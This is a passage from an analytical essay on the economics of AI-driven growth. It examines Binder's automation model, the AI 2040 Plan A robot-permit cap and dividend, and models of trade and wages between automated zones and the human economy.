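AI 2027 relies on this effect for its special economic zones to double in less than a year. The scenario implies a doubling time of 7.6 months, which would require the human economy to supply about 80% as much new capital as the zones make for themselves. That might be possible at first, but would soon become impossible if the human economy grew much more slowly than the zones.

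The model also gives the time until the autonomous sector produces as much as the old economy. Suppose the old economy's yearly output is Y, it invests a fraction f of this in the new sector, and the sector needs κ dollars of capital for each dollar of yearly output. The two economies are the same size when K = κY, which happens after

T = (1/g) × ln(1 + gκ/f) years.

If the sector doubles every year and capital is worth three times output, investing 0.1% of world output a year gives 11 years, 1% gives 7.7 years and 10% gives 4.4 years. Investing ten times as much never saves more than 3.3 years, because that is how long the sector takes to grow tenfold by itself. Binder's own figures for the United States are about five years if investors divert 13% of GDP, which is all the country now spends on structures, equipment and housing, and about twelve years if they divert 0.1%.

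A capital-output ratio of three is too high for a sector that doubles every year, because the sector would have to invest twice its own output annually. That ratio describes today's economy, where much of the capital is housing and offices. The sector can need at most $1.44 of capital for each dollar of net output. At that ratio, it would catch up about a year sooner, after 6.7 years with a 1% investment or 3.5 years with 10%.

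### How long the whole economy would take

An economy can't turn haircuts and hospital visits into machine tools, and it has few factories that make machine tools. The simple model ignores these limits by assuming that a dollar of GDP can always buy a dollar's worth of machines. Binder therefore also models the transition with 71 industries, where each industry's output depends on the capital it has already installed. A planner chooses what to build next, and consumption cannot fall below today's level.

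Output of machinery and metals doubles within months, because today's economy makes so little of them compared with what fast growth requires. Electricity and other utilities are the slowest of the important industries because they are already large and need a lot of capital to expand, so Binder uses them to measure the progress of the whole economy. With plants running around the clock and no construction delays, utilities reach twice their present size after 2.4 years, four times after 3.8 years and eight times after 4.9 years. At current operating hours, the same growth takes 4.3, 6.2 and 7.7 years.

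The next table adds construction delays and limits on reinvestment, with plants still running around the clock. Each cell gives the years until utilities reach two and four times their present size.

| Share of output reinvested | No delay | Half-year delay | One-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 70% | 2.4 and 3.8 | 4.1 and 6.0 | 5.6 and 7.8 |
| Up to 50% | 2.6 and 4.5 | 4.3 and 6.6 | 5.8 and 8.4 |
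| Up to 30% | 3.8 and 6.6 | 5.3 and 8.5 | 6.7 and over 10 |

Binder thinks the first doubling would most plausibly take four to five years. Reinvesting more than about 70% of output barely speeds up growth, because industries that make capital goods can't expand any faster. Without construction delays, utilities would double in under six years even if people kept consuming 80% of output.

He also finds that scrapping existing buildings and equipment for parts would save a few months at most, because most of them are either in use or, like housing, useless for making factories. This counts against Kokotajlo and Lifland's expectation that a new robot economy would benefit hugely from cannibalising equipment, though they describe a small zone that could take what it needed from a much larger economy.

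The model has more than 20 million robots around year four and hundreds of millions by year eight, which Binder considers broadly comparable to Denain and Rivière's forecast for humanoids. But he treats robots as a blend of machinery, electronics, vehicles and electrical equipment, so his tables can't reveal a shortage of one small part, such as the high-precision reducers that Denain and Rivière consider the tightest limit. Reducers are only a tiny part of the machinery industry.

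The model also assumes that AI and robots work well everywhere from the start, and leaves out the time investors would need to recognise the opportunity and learn to build automated factories. Binder notes an error in the other direction, since industry will probably be more automated by the time AI can do everything.

### Chip factories

One reader suggested that advanced computer chips might limit growth the most, because the industry is very complex and its factories take a long time to build. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the capital an automated economy needs, and that a longer lead time only means starting more factories earlier. If a chip plant takes two years to build and the economy doubles every year, builders must start building four times as much capacity as the economy needs at that time, which is expensive but affordable for a small industry.

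The tables are not well suited to testing this because they combine the most advanced chips with much simpler ones, and Binder's capital figures come from only about 70 broad industries. His estimate therefore assumes that chip plants need no more capital per dollar of output than the electronics industry in general, although they are some of the most expensive factories in the world. The case where robots and computing cost ten times as much partly allows for this error, and in that case the economy still doubles every year and a half at wartime hours.

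In Part 3, Binder allows 90 days to process an advanced chip and adds time to get new plants working, but assumes that AI would cut both to about a third. None of this answers the objection for the first few years, when a handful of specialised suppliers might be unable to expand quickly at any price. He said he doubted that chips would be a bottleneck but had not investigated this in detail, and that the broad categories might hide one.

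### Metals and fuel

As miners use up the best deposits, they need more equipment for every ton of metal. This matters most for copper. The average ore contained about 2% copper in 1900 and about 0.5% today. In an economy ten times as large, miners would be using ore with about 0.15% copper and would need 3.3 times as much equipment per ton. Below roughly 0.1%, the copper is bound up in ordinary rock, and extracting it takes an estimated 100 to 1,000 times as much energy.

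Metal depletion would do little to slow the first few doublings. Binder calculates that depletion of all metals would reduce the growth rate from 0.79 to about 0.77 a year. Mining is a small part of the economy, and aluminium, which makes up about 8% of the Earth's crust, can replace copper in most electrical uses. An aluminium cable has to be thicker than a copper one, but weighs half as much.

Oil is a more serious problem. The world has burned about 1,570 billion barrels and can recover roughly 1,500 billion more. Binder estimates that duplicating today's capital stock would take 700 to 1,000 billion barrels, and expanding it fivefold would take 2,500 to 3,500 billion. An economy using today's methods would therefore run out before its third doubling. Coal would last much longer, but burning that much of it would be catastrophic for the climate.

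The alternative is to run everything on electricity, which needs more capital. At the costs projected for 2030, and not counting construction delays, the economy would double every 1.4 years on nuclear power and every 1.5 years on solar panels with four hours of battery storage. At 2023 costs, the doubling time with solar would be 1.9 years. Four hours of storage is too little for a reliable supply, as Binder acknowledged to a reader, so the true cost would be higher unless technology improved.

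This makes the headline doubling time of 1.2 years somewhat optimistic. That figure accounts for the switch away from fossil fuels only by doubling the capital that mining needs, which slows growth much less than rebuilding the power supply would. With solar power and batteries at 2030 costs and the same construction delays, the doubling time would be about 1.7 years.

### Whether people would choose this much growth

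Binder's planner puts nearly everything into growth. The US economy has no such planner, so high returns would have to persuade owners to do the same. Binder expects investors to outbid other buyers for machinery and building workers, which would make physical goods more expensive at first. The incentive to invest would be strong. If capital can reproduce itself at 59% a year, someone who put off buying a $50,000 car and invested the money could have about $160,000 after two years.

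Economists usually model the choice between consuming and investing with a formula named after the mathematician Frank Ramsey. If ρ is the rate at which people discount the future and η measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value to them, the best growth rate is

(maximum growth rate − ρ) / η.

With a discount rate of 10% and η equal to 1.5, growth falls from the maximum rate of 0.59 per year to about 0.32, a doubling time of 2.2 years. Sustaining that rate would require reinvesting a little over half of output. A 10% discount rate is high, but Binder thinks people might reasonably discount the future more if they feared a catastrophe. He doesn't entirely trust the formula in such unfamiliar conditions, and he expects competition between firms and countries to push reinvestment higher.

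Some jobs may also stay with people because of law, preference or technical difficulty. Binder argues that if people still had to do one task in twenty, production could grow 20-fold, or just over four doublings, before it ran short of workers, because workers from the automated tasks could move to the remaining ones. This requires nearly the whole workforce to be willing and able to do the tasks machines can't, which is plausible for supervising a building site but much less so for work that takes years of training.

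The result also depends heavily on how many hours plants run. Binder's lowest estimate combines current working hours with costlier mining, construction delays and Ramsey's formula. It gives a doubling time of three years, or growth of 26% a year. That is ten times current growth measured at market exchange rates, but slightly below the threshold for explosive growth.

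## Plan A: growth held back by a cap on robots

Governments could also agree to hold an automated economy's growth below its limit. In *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario that AI Futures Project released in July 2026, the United States, China and most other countries cap how many robots and AI chips each may have, and output still grows about 85% a year.

The AI Futures Project's announcement, *AI 2040*, calls the plan a recommendation and not a prediction. In the story, America makes only good choices while other countries behave as they naturally would, as Scott Alexander explains in *Introducing Plan A*. The growth figures are still forecasts, because the group is predicting the effects its recommended policies would have. According to *What Is AI 2040?*, a guide by Hamamoto (2026), five of the scenario's six authors put the chance of Plan A happening at 3–15%. The group revised the text several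 times after July, and Hamamoto's figures come from the version of 4 October 2026.

### Why the plan limits robots

In the scenario, the US and Chinese governments agree in 2029 to inspect each other's datacentres and pause the training of new AI. Without this deal, superintelligence would arrive around 2030. Most other countries soon join the deal, and research resumes in 2030, nearly all of it open to the public. AI matches top human experts in 2035, when governments pause progress again, and superintelligence does not arrive until 2040. For much of the 2030s, the economy therefore has AI that can do most jobs but is not superintelligent.

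Each side needs a way to punish the other for breaking the deal. China puts its new datacentres in Canada and the United States puts its own in Mongolia, where the rival could easily attack them. A country that broke the deal would lose much of its computing power. Robots weaken this threat, because a country with enough of them could quickly rebuild its chip plants. Peter McCluskey, who reviewed the scenario in *Plan A by AI 2040*, says the robot cap is meant partly to preserve the threat and partly to soften the shock to jobs.

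The member countries confine AI-run industry to special economic zones and monitor it much as they monitor datacentres. The zones are meant to keep industry where inspectors can count the robots, unlike those in AI 2027, which free it from rules. McCluskey isn't sure what to make of the geographical limits. He also wonders whether the cap is redundant, since the plan already calls for governments to bomb the robots or make them self-destruct if the deal breaks down. However, he questions how reliable that would be.

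### How the permits work

In the scenario, production of robots and computing power can grow at most fourfold each year. In 2032 the American cap is 80 million robots and computing power equal to five billion H100s, Nvidia chips that AI companies used widely in the mid-2020s. A company needs a permit for each robot and can trade permits with other companies.

Governments have long used this system, called cap and trade, to limit pollution. Suppose an extra robot would bring in $250,000 more than it costs at a warehouse, but only $120,000 more than it costs at a laundry. If the laundry owns the last permit, it can sell the permit to the warehouse for $200,000, which leaves the laundry $80,000 better off and the warehouse $50,000 better off. The total number of robots stays the same, but they go where they are worth most, without officials having to decide who gets them.

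In the scenario, companies want robots so badly that a permit costs around $200,000. McCluskey would expect a higher price. A rough test uses the robot from *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, which costs $100,000 and earns $225,000 a year after running costs. If investors can earn 85% a year elsewhere, that income is worth about $265,000 to them even if it lasts forever, so they would pay up to $165,000 for a permanent permit. If they can earn only 30% elsewhere, they would pay up to $650,000. The scenario's price is therefore reasonable for an economy that grows 85% a year, but too low for a slower one in which robots still earn today's wages.

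### One doubling a year or two

Fourfold growth a year means doubling every six months. But *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a forum summary of an interview with Kokotajlo, gives the limit as one doubling a year. Fourfold is probably the correct cap, because McCluskey quotes the rule directly from the scenario. The scenario's figures for computing power suggest that growth comes close to that cap only in the early years.

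According to Hamamoto, 2,800 H100s make up 0.001% of the world's computing power early in the deal, so the world total is equivalent to 280 million H100s. Countries later divide chips and robots, with 35% going to the United States, 20% to China and 45% to everyone else. Given the American share, the American cap for 2032 implies a world total of about 14 billion H100s. By 2034 the total is 60 billion.

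| Date | World computing power (H100s) | Yearly multiplier since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| About the end of 2029 | 280 million | – |
| 2032 | 14 billion | 3.7 |
| 2034 | 60 billion | 2.0 |

The dates are approximate, and the 35% share may not apply exactly in 2032. But the forum summary could describe the later years.

The number of robots depends heavily on the growth rate. If the number of American robots quadrupled every year from 80 million in 2032, it would reach 1.3 trillion in 2039, or nearly 4,000 per person. Doubling every year would instead produce 10 billion, or about 30 per person. At 100 watts each, 1.3 trillion robots would use seven times as much energy as humanity does now, so the slower rate is much more plausible for the late 2030s.

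A limit of fourfold growth a year is also quite loose. Humanoid output grew that fast from 2022 to 2025, though from almost nothing. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder estimates that a fully automated economy would double in about 1.2 years with current production methods and in four to eight months with better ones. A cap that allows doubling every six months can restrain robots and chips while they are a small part of the economy. Once they are a large part, shortages of steel, power and machine tools might slow their growth more than the cap does.

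### What growth of 85% implies

Hamamoto reports that American output grows about 50% in 2032. According to McCluskey, growth then rises to a little over 80% in 2033 and stays there through 2039. The forum summary rounds this to 85%, a rate at which the economy doubles every 13.5 months. The 80,000 Hours interview describes the economy as roughly doubling every year.

According to a footnote that a reader quotes under AI Futures Project's announcement, world output rises roughly 200-fold during the 2030s. At 85% growth a year, that would take 8.6 years, so the two figures are compatible only if fast growth starts early. If the whole world followed the American path, with 50% growth in 2032 and 85% in each of the next seven years, output would rise 111-fold. To reach 200-fold, output would also have to grow about 34% a year in 2030 and 2031, before the chapter in which explosive growth begins.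 Other countries might grow faster than the United States, since many start out poorer, or the footnote may be a loose approximation.

### Why output grows more slowly than robots

AI Futures Project describes its growth model in a supplement on the plan's economics. In the model, AI first learns to do more tasks, and robots then replace most human labour. Eventually the robot and chip industries can make everything they need to expand, and permits limit how fast they grow. The group is uncertain about the resulting numbers and confident only that AI would transform the economy and make governments very rich.

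In this model, the number of robots quadruples or doubles each year while output rises only 85%, mainly because the economy needs other things besides robots. Suppose robots and chips account for a share a of production and everything else stays fixed. In the common textbook form from the first section, multiplying their number by m multiplies output by m^a. Quadrupling the robots would then raise output by 85% if the share were 44%, while doubling them would require a share of 89% to get the same growth.

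In the scenario, AI and robots do about 20% of all work by value in 2032 and about 85% in 2035. With these figures as the share, output grows by 32% in 2032 if robots quadruple, and by 80% in 2035 if they double. The second result is very close to the scenario's own growth rate. This check is rough because it leaves out factories, land and everything else that isn't labour, but it is another reason to think that robots and chips double about once a year by the mid-2030s.

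Output would lag behind robots for other reasons too. Companies give their first robots the most valuable jobs, so later robots add less. The supply of land doesn't grow, and Hamamoto notes that its price rises in the scenario as manufactured goods become cheap. Falling prices also reduce the weight of those goods in GDP.

### The citizen's dividend

Governments collect the permit fees, and the United States pays most of its share to its adult citizens. In the October version, this citizen's dividend starts at $45,000 a person in 2032 and reaches about $1 million in 2035. By 2040 every American has an income of at least $10 million. All these figures are in 2025 dollars.

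Hamamoto's article originally gave $25,000 for 2033 and $1.6 million for 2035, but he later corrected it. The $1.6 million figure was probably never AI Futures Project's estimate, because a critic who responded within days of the release also quoted $1 million for 2035.

The first dividend is affordable on the scenario's own numbers. The United States has about 270 million adults, so a dividend of $45,000 each would cost about $12 trillion. If the number of American robots quadrupled to 80 million in 2032, companies would need 60 million new permits, which would bring in about that much at $200,000 each. If the number only doubled to 80 million, robot permits would bring in $8 trillion, and chip permits would have to cover the rest.

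The 2035 dividend, which would cost $270 trillion, is harder to reconcile with them. If American output grows 3% a year from $30 trillion in 2025 and then follows the scenario from 2032, it reaches about $340 trillion in 2035. The dividend's share of output would rise from 23% to nearly 80% in three years. Even if output were already 30% higher when the boom began, the share would still be about 60%.

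For the economy to keep growing at 85% a year, Americans would have to invest most of their million dollars, for example by buying shares in robot companies. If they spent all of a dividend worth 80% of output, only 20% would be left to reinvest. Under the growth equation from the first section, with 5% of machines wearing out each year, machines would then have to produce 4.5 times their own value annually to sustain that growth, which is far more than any of the estimates so far support.

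The plan is much less generous to other countries. People outside the United States receive an average of $1,200 in 2032 and $9,000 in 2035, when Americans receive over 100 times as much. AI Futures Project calls this "a concession to political reality" and does not consider it fair. According to the footnote about world output, the average person's wealth also rises about 200-fold, but that average does not show the large differences between Americans and everyone else.

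By the time the dividend is large, few Americans need a job. 80,000 Hours puts the share in paid work at 8%, which the forum summary dates to 2036–37. But in the October version, the employment rate falls from 52% in 2033 to 17% in 2038, so the 8% must come from a different measure or a different version. The October figure is safer to use, although either would mean that most adults no longer work for pay.

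### Krier's objections and the reply

Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, doubts that real output will grow 50% in 2032. AI Futures Project reprints and answers his criticism in *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*. Krier argues that the model moves much too quickly from AI that can do a task to robots that are reliable, legal and well integrated into businesses, and from there to industry that reproduces its own capital. He also thinks the group assumes that AI companies would collect all the profits and that publishing their algorithms would hardly reduce those profits. In his view, capping robots and chips is central planning that creates "state-administered scarcity rents".

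AI Futures Project denies several of these assumptions. It expects AI companies to gain the most, but it also expects owners of chips and robots to earn large profits. It expects open research to cut AI companies' profits dramatically, and it doesn't propose nationalising AI companies. In the discussion below the reply, a member of the group defends permits as a market-based form of regulation and argues that the real disagreement is about how capable AI will become. He writes that if AI can automate the whole supply chain for robots and chips, any reasonable model predicts fast exponential growth. Another participant answers that someone can expect superintelligence and still expect it to spread slowly. Hamamoto notes that the group later softened its reply and withdrew two claims.

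The reply does not fully answer Krier's point about timing. Binder assumes full automation from the start and still finds that electricity output would most plausibly take four to five years to double, because today's economy has too few machine-tool factories. In the scenario, AI and robots do only a fifth of the work in 2032, yet output grows 50% that year. Office work, which AI can expand without new factories, could explain some of the difference. But an economy that still needs people for most of its work would have to reorganise extraordinarily fast.

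Krier's complaint about central planning is partly right. Governments decide how many robots there are, and if permit fees paid for a dividend worth 60–80% of output, most of a country's income would pass through the state. But companies remain private and decide where to use robots, so the plan is much less intrusive than one in which the government assigns each robot to a factory.

James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favours free markets, is similarly sceptical. *Superintelligence soon* (Pethokoukis, 2026) finds the economic argument weak even for readers who accept the technology. Hamamoto reports Pethokoukis's comment that 50% growth over five years would already be extraordinary for a rich economy. That is 8.4% a year. Past growth is good evidence of how slowly rich economies normally change, but none of them had machines that could do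 most human work.

In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, a survey of the debate, Zvi Mowshowitz considers the growth forecasts too optimistic but not crazy, and thinks the plan would still work if growth were slower. That seems true of the limits on AI research. Slower growth is a bigger threat to the dividend, because companies pay for permits only when they want more robots than the cap allows. If factories could supply only 40 million robots to the United States by 2032, 40 million permits would go unused and the price of a permit would fall to almost nothing. Slower robot production would protect manual jobs for longer, but AI could still replace office workers, who would then have to rely on fees from chip permits alone.

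### Whether factories could keep up

If the American cap is 35% of the total, the world has about 230 million robots in 2032. Denain and Rivière consider output of 5 to 10 million humanoids a year plausible by the end of 2030. If factories made 10 million in 2030 and quadrupled production in each of the next two years, the world would have about 210 million by the end of 2032. If they made 3 million in 2030, the top of the range Denain and Rivière call clearly achievable, the same growth would produce only about 63 million. The cap therefore limits production in 2032 only if nearly everything goes well before then, or if "robot" includes much simpler machines.

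The supply of parts would also have to grow. Quadrupling to 230 million robots means building about 170 million in one year. If these were humanoids, they would need around 340 times the current supply of precision reducers. Denain and Rivière think a 10- to 30-fold increase is plausible by 2030 after a demand shock, so supply would then have to grow at least another elevenfold in two years.

One reader asked the scenario's team whether shortages of power, chips or capable robots could hold up the expansion for years. The team replied that these bottlenecks are real but won't prevent the forecast growth, and that companies close to automating AI research are probably also close to having robots that can build and run mines and power plants. A second reader, who had spent a lot of time in industrial plants, disagreed with the claim about robots. He pointed out that even folding sheet metal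 is extremely difficult for AI to learn, and that many factory jobs that look basic need specialists. Even in a very optimistic case, he expected factories that build themselves to take years to start running, largely because of permits, raw materials and transport. The team's argument is plausible for the robots' software, but it doesn't explain how a gear maker could expand elevenfold in two years.

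McCluskey expects growth of 30–60% a year, or a doubling every 1.5 to 2.6 years. From 2033 through 2039, output would rise between 6- and 27-fold, compared with 74-fold at 85% a year. He expects this slower growth even though he thinks governments will adopt weaker restrictions than Plan A's, so the disagreement is larger than the difference in growth rates. But he expects robots to spread sooner than they do in the scenario. His median date for a large shock to employment is 2031, so a cap starting in 2032 would come a little late.

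### Agreeing on a cap

McCluskey considers the robot cap the hardest part of the deal to negotiate, because there is no obvious way to divide the permits. Dividing them by population would reduce China's current lead in robots, while dividing them by the number of robots each country already has would preserve that lead, and the United States would object. Governments would also argue over what counts as a robot, for example whether to include industrial arms or vacuum cleaners.

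The scenario gives the United States 1.75 times as many robots as China. If both countries then grew at the same capped rate, that ratio would stay the same, so the first negotiation would set their relative industrial power for as long as the deal lasted. Some of the critics Mowshowitz quotes doubt that China would accept permanent second place or that the United States would accept equality. He agrees that acceptable terms would be hard to find, but points out that many past agreements looked impossible until both sides had enough to gain.

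McCluskey worries that American politics would complicate the deal further, with Democrats demanding a low cap to protect jobs and Republicans a high one to create wealth. He suggests leaving robots out of the main deal for a year or two, since the danger that they would rebuild chip plants is small at first. That would make the deal easier to sign, but companies would own many more robots by the time governments tried to limit them, and would have more to lose from a cap.

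### Whether the limits would last

Binder expects competition between countries to raise investment, but it would also make an agreed growth limit unstable. If one country grows 150% a year while an equally large rival keeps to 100%, it is 25% larger after one year, twice as large after about three and nine times as large after ten. The ratios would be the same if one country's robot stock grew fivefold each year and the other's fourfold. A government that feared falling behind like this would have good reason to break the limit before its rival did.

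This is mainly a danger if a country defects openly. Suppose it hides 1% of its robots in a secret zone, where they multiply fivefold each year while its legal robots multiply fourfold. The hidden robots would take more than 20 years to catch up with the legal ones, and they would need mines, power and transport visible to satellites. If a whole country abandoned the cap, inspectors would notice within months, when its advantage was still small, and its rival could respond. Growth limits might therefore be easier to enforce than limits on AI research. A commenter on AI Futures Project's announcement noted that if both governments learned an extremely efficient way to build superintelligence, either could use it without the other knowing.

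The plan's supporters don't expect the deal to be very durable. In a comment under *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, someone who appears to belong to the scenario's team estimated about a 50% chance that the deal would dissolve or seriously weaken before 2040, and only about a 10% chance that a secret AI project would match top human experts undetected by then. According to Hamamoto, Alexander compares the deal with nuclear treaties. The START agreements between the United States and Russia limited warheads for decades before the last one expired in 2026, while the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years.

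In the scenario, countries ban a training method if a majority of them, weighted by bargaining power, considers it unsafe. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that this merely gives strong countries better information with which to pressure weak ones. If industrial strength adds to bargaining power, every government has another reason to want more than its share of robots.

Davidson worries that if the deal collapsed, the race to superintelligence would be much faster than if there had never been a deal, because the plan lets computing power grow for years while it holds back AI research. McCluskey is less worried, since researchers would by then know more about making AI safe. He also doubts that a faster race is necessarily much more dangerous.

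A tighter cap would reduce this danger but might make the deal less popular. McCluskey expects a near-total halt to AI development to be less politically stable than Plan A because the economy would grow much more slowly, whereas a $45,000 dividend would give voters a reason to support the limits. One commenter under the announcement would still prefer heavy restrictions on chip supply, and estimates that these alone could delay superintelligence by 15 to 30 years in many cases. Far fewer chips would also mean less AI to run factories and robots, and probably much less growth to pay for a dividend.

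## Trade between an automated zone and the human economy

How much an automated zone's growth would benefit people outside it depends on what the zone and the human economy buy from each other, and at what prices. In *Comments on GWP Growth*, a review of Davidson's report on explosive growth, the economist Anton Korinek imagines two islands that trade. The people on one island sell oil and other simple goods, and their technology barely improves. The AIs on the other sell services, and their technology doubles every year.

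People are amazed by the services but spend only a small part of their income on them. They also pay more for energy every year, which offsets some of the benefit. If each island measures its own output, human GDP rises modestly while AI GDP almost doubles every year. Korinek thinks this could continue indefinitely. He considers an AI take-off with relatively flat human GDP one of the central scenarios.

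### Whose purchases count

Both measurements can be correct because a price index weights each good's price by that good's share of the buyer's spending. Suppose machine-made goods halve in price every year, other prices stay the same, and each island has a constant income in dollars. If people spend 5% of their income on machine-made goods, the cost of their purchases falls to 0.5^0.05, or 96.6%, of what it was a year earlier, so the same income buys 3.5% more. If the AIs spend 95% of their income on machine-made goods, their costs fall to 51.8%, and they can buy 93% more.

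If people also spend 6% of their income on energy, a 10% rise in energy prices cuts their growth from 3.5% to 2.9%. An 80% rise would leave them slightly worse off than before, despite the cheap AI services.

The next table leaves out the energy price and varies only the weight of machine-made goods.

| Share of spending on machine-made goods | Growth a year | Growth over ten years |
|---|---|---|
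| 5% | 3.5% | 1.4-fold |
| 20% | 15% | 4-fold |
| 50% | 41% | 32-fold |
| 66% | 58% | about 100-fold |
| 95% | 93% | 724-fold |

The quantity of machine-made goods rises 1,024-fold in every row. For total output to grow 100-fold in a decade, these goods must account for about two thirds of spending throughout. The 200-fold growth in Plan A would require about three quarters. Measuring output at one fixed set of prices would make the result even more arbitrary. If machine-made goods start with a 5% share of spending, output grows 52-fold at the first year's prices but only 5% at the last year's, so statisticians update the weights regularly.

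Computing has already followed this pattern. In *What remains scarce after AGI* (2026), Dwarkesh Patel's interview with the economists Alex Imas and Phil Trammell, Patel points out that the number of transistors has grown at least a trillionfold, while the share of the economy spent on computing has fallen. The interview also includes a counterexample: an Nvidia H100 chip costs more to rent than it did three years earlier, because better AI models have made it more useful. If people keep finding valuable new uses for machines, prices will fall more slowly and machine-made goods will make up a larger share of the economy.

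GDP counts only final goods, so it includes a new datacentre as investment but doesn't separately count the intermediate goods, such as electricity and maintenance, that an AI company buys to run it. Korinek (2019), in *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents (AIAs)*, divides US GDP for 2018 into human consumption (68%), investment, which he treats as spending on machines (18%), and government spending, which humans and machines share (17%). He argues that these figures don't show most of what AI uses. Darden School of Business' *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents* reports his estimate that the AI economy had grown at double-digit rates for a decade while the human economy almost stagnated. That comparison treats companies such as Google and Facebook as separate from the people who own and use them, so it is more an illustration than a measurement.

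The problem of intermediate goods is also smaller for a fast-growing zone. The zones in AI 2027 mostly build new factories and robots, which GDP counts as investment. Measured GDP could therefore rise enormously while people's consumption grew 3.5% a year.

### What each side could sell

The zone could offer manufactured goods and services such as software, design and medical advice. People could offer their labour, existing machines, minerals, land and permission to operate.

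Some of the things the human economy can offer the zone would keep their value much longer than others. Existing machines matter mainly while the zone is small, because only then do imports speed up its growth. Labour is valuable until robots become cheaper than human workers. Land and permission could become more valuable as robots multiply, because more robots need more space and landowners can't make more land. Plan A's $200,000 robot permits are an example of a price for permission.

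Higher resource prices also help whoever sells them. In the two-island story, people both buy and sell energy, so someone who owns an oil well could become rich while a neighbour struggles to pay for heating.

### A worked example of comparative advantage

Suppose one unit of the zone, a group of robots and the computers that run them, can make 100 tools or 100 meals an hour, while a person can make one tool or five meals. The zone is better at both, but it gives up one tool for every meal it cooks, while a person gives up only a fifth of a tool. People therefore have a comparative advantage in cooking. At any price between 0.2 and 1 tool per meal, both sides gain if people cook and the zone makes tools.

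At 0.6 tools per meal, a person who can either cook five meals or make one tool in an hour can get three tools by cooking and trading. Twenty people can trade an hour's cooking, 100 meals, for 60 tools, which is 40 more than they could have made. The zone also gains 40 tools, because it gives up 60 for the meals instead of the 100 it would forgo by cooking them itself. The zone could resell the meals, since robots don't eat, and the same arithmetic applies to any other product that both sides can make.

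The price changes as the zone grows. Robots multiply while the number of people stays the same, so the zone eventually wants more meals than people can cook and has to make the rest itself, giving up one tool for each. Restrepo (2025) explains in *We Won't be Missed* that a sufficiently large country makes both goods, and its own costs set their relative price. People would then receive one tool per meal, or five tools an hour, which is the best possible rate for them, and the zone would gain nothing from the trade.

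This trade may benefit people, but it also ties their wage to the cost of a machine. An hour of a person's cooking is worth a twentieth of an hour of a zone unit's time, so if zone units become cheaper, the person's wage falls too. A commenter under *What about the horses* similarly argues that comparative advantage arguments usually assume a fixed number of workers, but manufacturers could add engines much faster than breeders could add horses.

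### When a job does not pay for food

A low wage is harmless if everything else becomes equally cheap. In the next table, each meal needs ingredients as well as cooking, and a person works eight hours a day.

| Zone unit, per hour | Person's wage, per hour | Ingredients, per meal | Price of a meal | Meals a day's pay buys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $400 | $20 | $1 | $5 | 32 |
| $20 | $1 | $0.05 | $0.25 | 32 |
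| $20 | $1 | $1 | $1.20 | 6.7 |
| $20 | $1 | $5 | $5.20 | 1.5 |

In the second row, the wage has fallen by 95% but the worker is no worse off. In the last row, robots and datacentres have driven up the price of farmland and energy, and a full day's work no longer pays for three meals. The worker has a comparative advantage in cooking in all four rows.

Matthew Barnett argues in Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (2025) that artificial general intelligence (AGI) could push wages below what people need to survive. He defines AGI as technology that can replace people in every kind of work, including physical work. He guesses that there is a one in three chance wages will fall below subsistence within 20 years, and a two in three chance within 100.

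Barnett argues that in the short term, AI workers could multiply faster than the factories, railways and other equipment they need. In the textbook production function from the first section, where labour earns two thirds of income, ten times as many workers sharing the same equipment would reduce wages by 54%, and a thousand times as many would reduce them by 90%. However, AI would also help build equipment and improve technology, and he accepts that this could keep wages steady or rising for many years. In Binder's model of the transition, machinery output doubles within months, so a severe shortage of equipment might not last long.

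In the long term, the scarce inputs are land and energy. If land earns a share c of income, and labour and equipment both increase m-fold, wages are multiplied by m^(−c). At a land share of 5%, a thousandfold increase in labour and equipment would lower wages by 29%, which a 41% improvement in technology would offset. At a share of 30%, the same increase would lower wages by 87%. The argument that wages will fall therefore depends on land and energy becoming much more important than they are now, or on technology no longer improving.

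Barnett expects technology to stop improving eventually. Productivity growth of just 1% a year for 30,000 years would make the economy about 10^129 times as productive, a factor far larger than the number of atoms in the observable universe. This is good evidence that progress must end at some point, but it doesn't support any particular forecast for the next 20 years.

Wages could also stay below subsistence. Before the Industrial Revolution, when workers earned too little to live on, the population shrank and wages recovered. But if robots can do the same work, the lower limit on wages is the cost of maintaining a robot, which could be much less than the cost of feeding a person.

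### What has to be true for wages to fall

Trammell, who works on the economics of AI at Epoch AI and Stanford, wrote a forum post on when full automation lowers wages. The table uses three of his production functions. In these, K is the amount of machinery, measured by how much it can do, and L is labour, which stays at one.

| How machines and people combine | Output | Wage if K = 1 | Wage if K = 100 | Wage if K = 10,000 |
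|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines can do everything but still help people a little | (√K + √L)² | 2 | 11 | 101 |
| Machines replace people at a fixed rate | K + L | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| As above, but everyone competes for fixed resources | √(K + L) | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.005 |

Labour's share of income falls towards zero in all three cases, but wages rise in the first and collapse only in the last. Trammell thinks many people who expect robots to lower wages overlook the assumption about fixed resources. If electricity could do a worker's job, electricity would be very valuable, but that alone would not make the worker less productive.

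Wages can also fall if investors move money from equipment for human workers to a sector that uses only robots, a possibility especially relevant to special economic zones. If the robot sector becomes more profitable, investors will move money there until both investments pay equally well. Suppose equipment earns a third of income in the human sector. A fourfold rise in the return on robots would then lead investors to withdraw seven eighths of workers' equipment, and wages would halve. Trammell and Korinek show that wages in this model rise only if the technology that helps workers improves fast enough, which with these numbers means more than half as fast as the robots.

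A commenter under *Automation only decreases wages if the economy becomes “decreasing returns to scale”* observes that workers in its model would be far better off if they cut themselves off from the robot sector. Governments could imitate this by limiting how much capital moves to the zone, but savers would lose the higher returns and the zone would grow more slowly at first.

### Restrepo's model

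Restrepo asks what happens in the long run if computing power can do all work, including physical work through machines, and keeps growing. He divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work, such as producing energy, must expand for the economy to keep growing. Supplementary work, which might include crafts and hospitality, can stay at its present level without limiting growth in the rest of the economy.

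All bottleneck work eventually becomes automated, though people may still do some of it. Output then equals a constant times the sum of all computing power and the computing power that workers save, plus what people add through supplementary work. A worker who saves the economy ten units of computing power earns the price of ten units. Supplementary work can't pay more than the cost of replacing it, or firms would automate it. Wages therefore stop growing with output, and labour's share of income falls towards zero.

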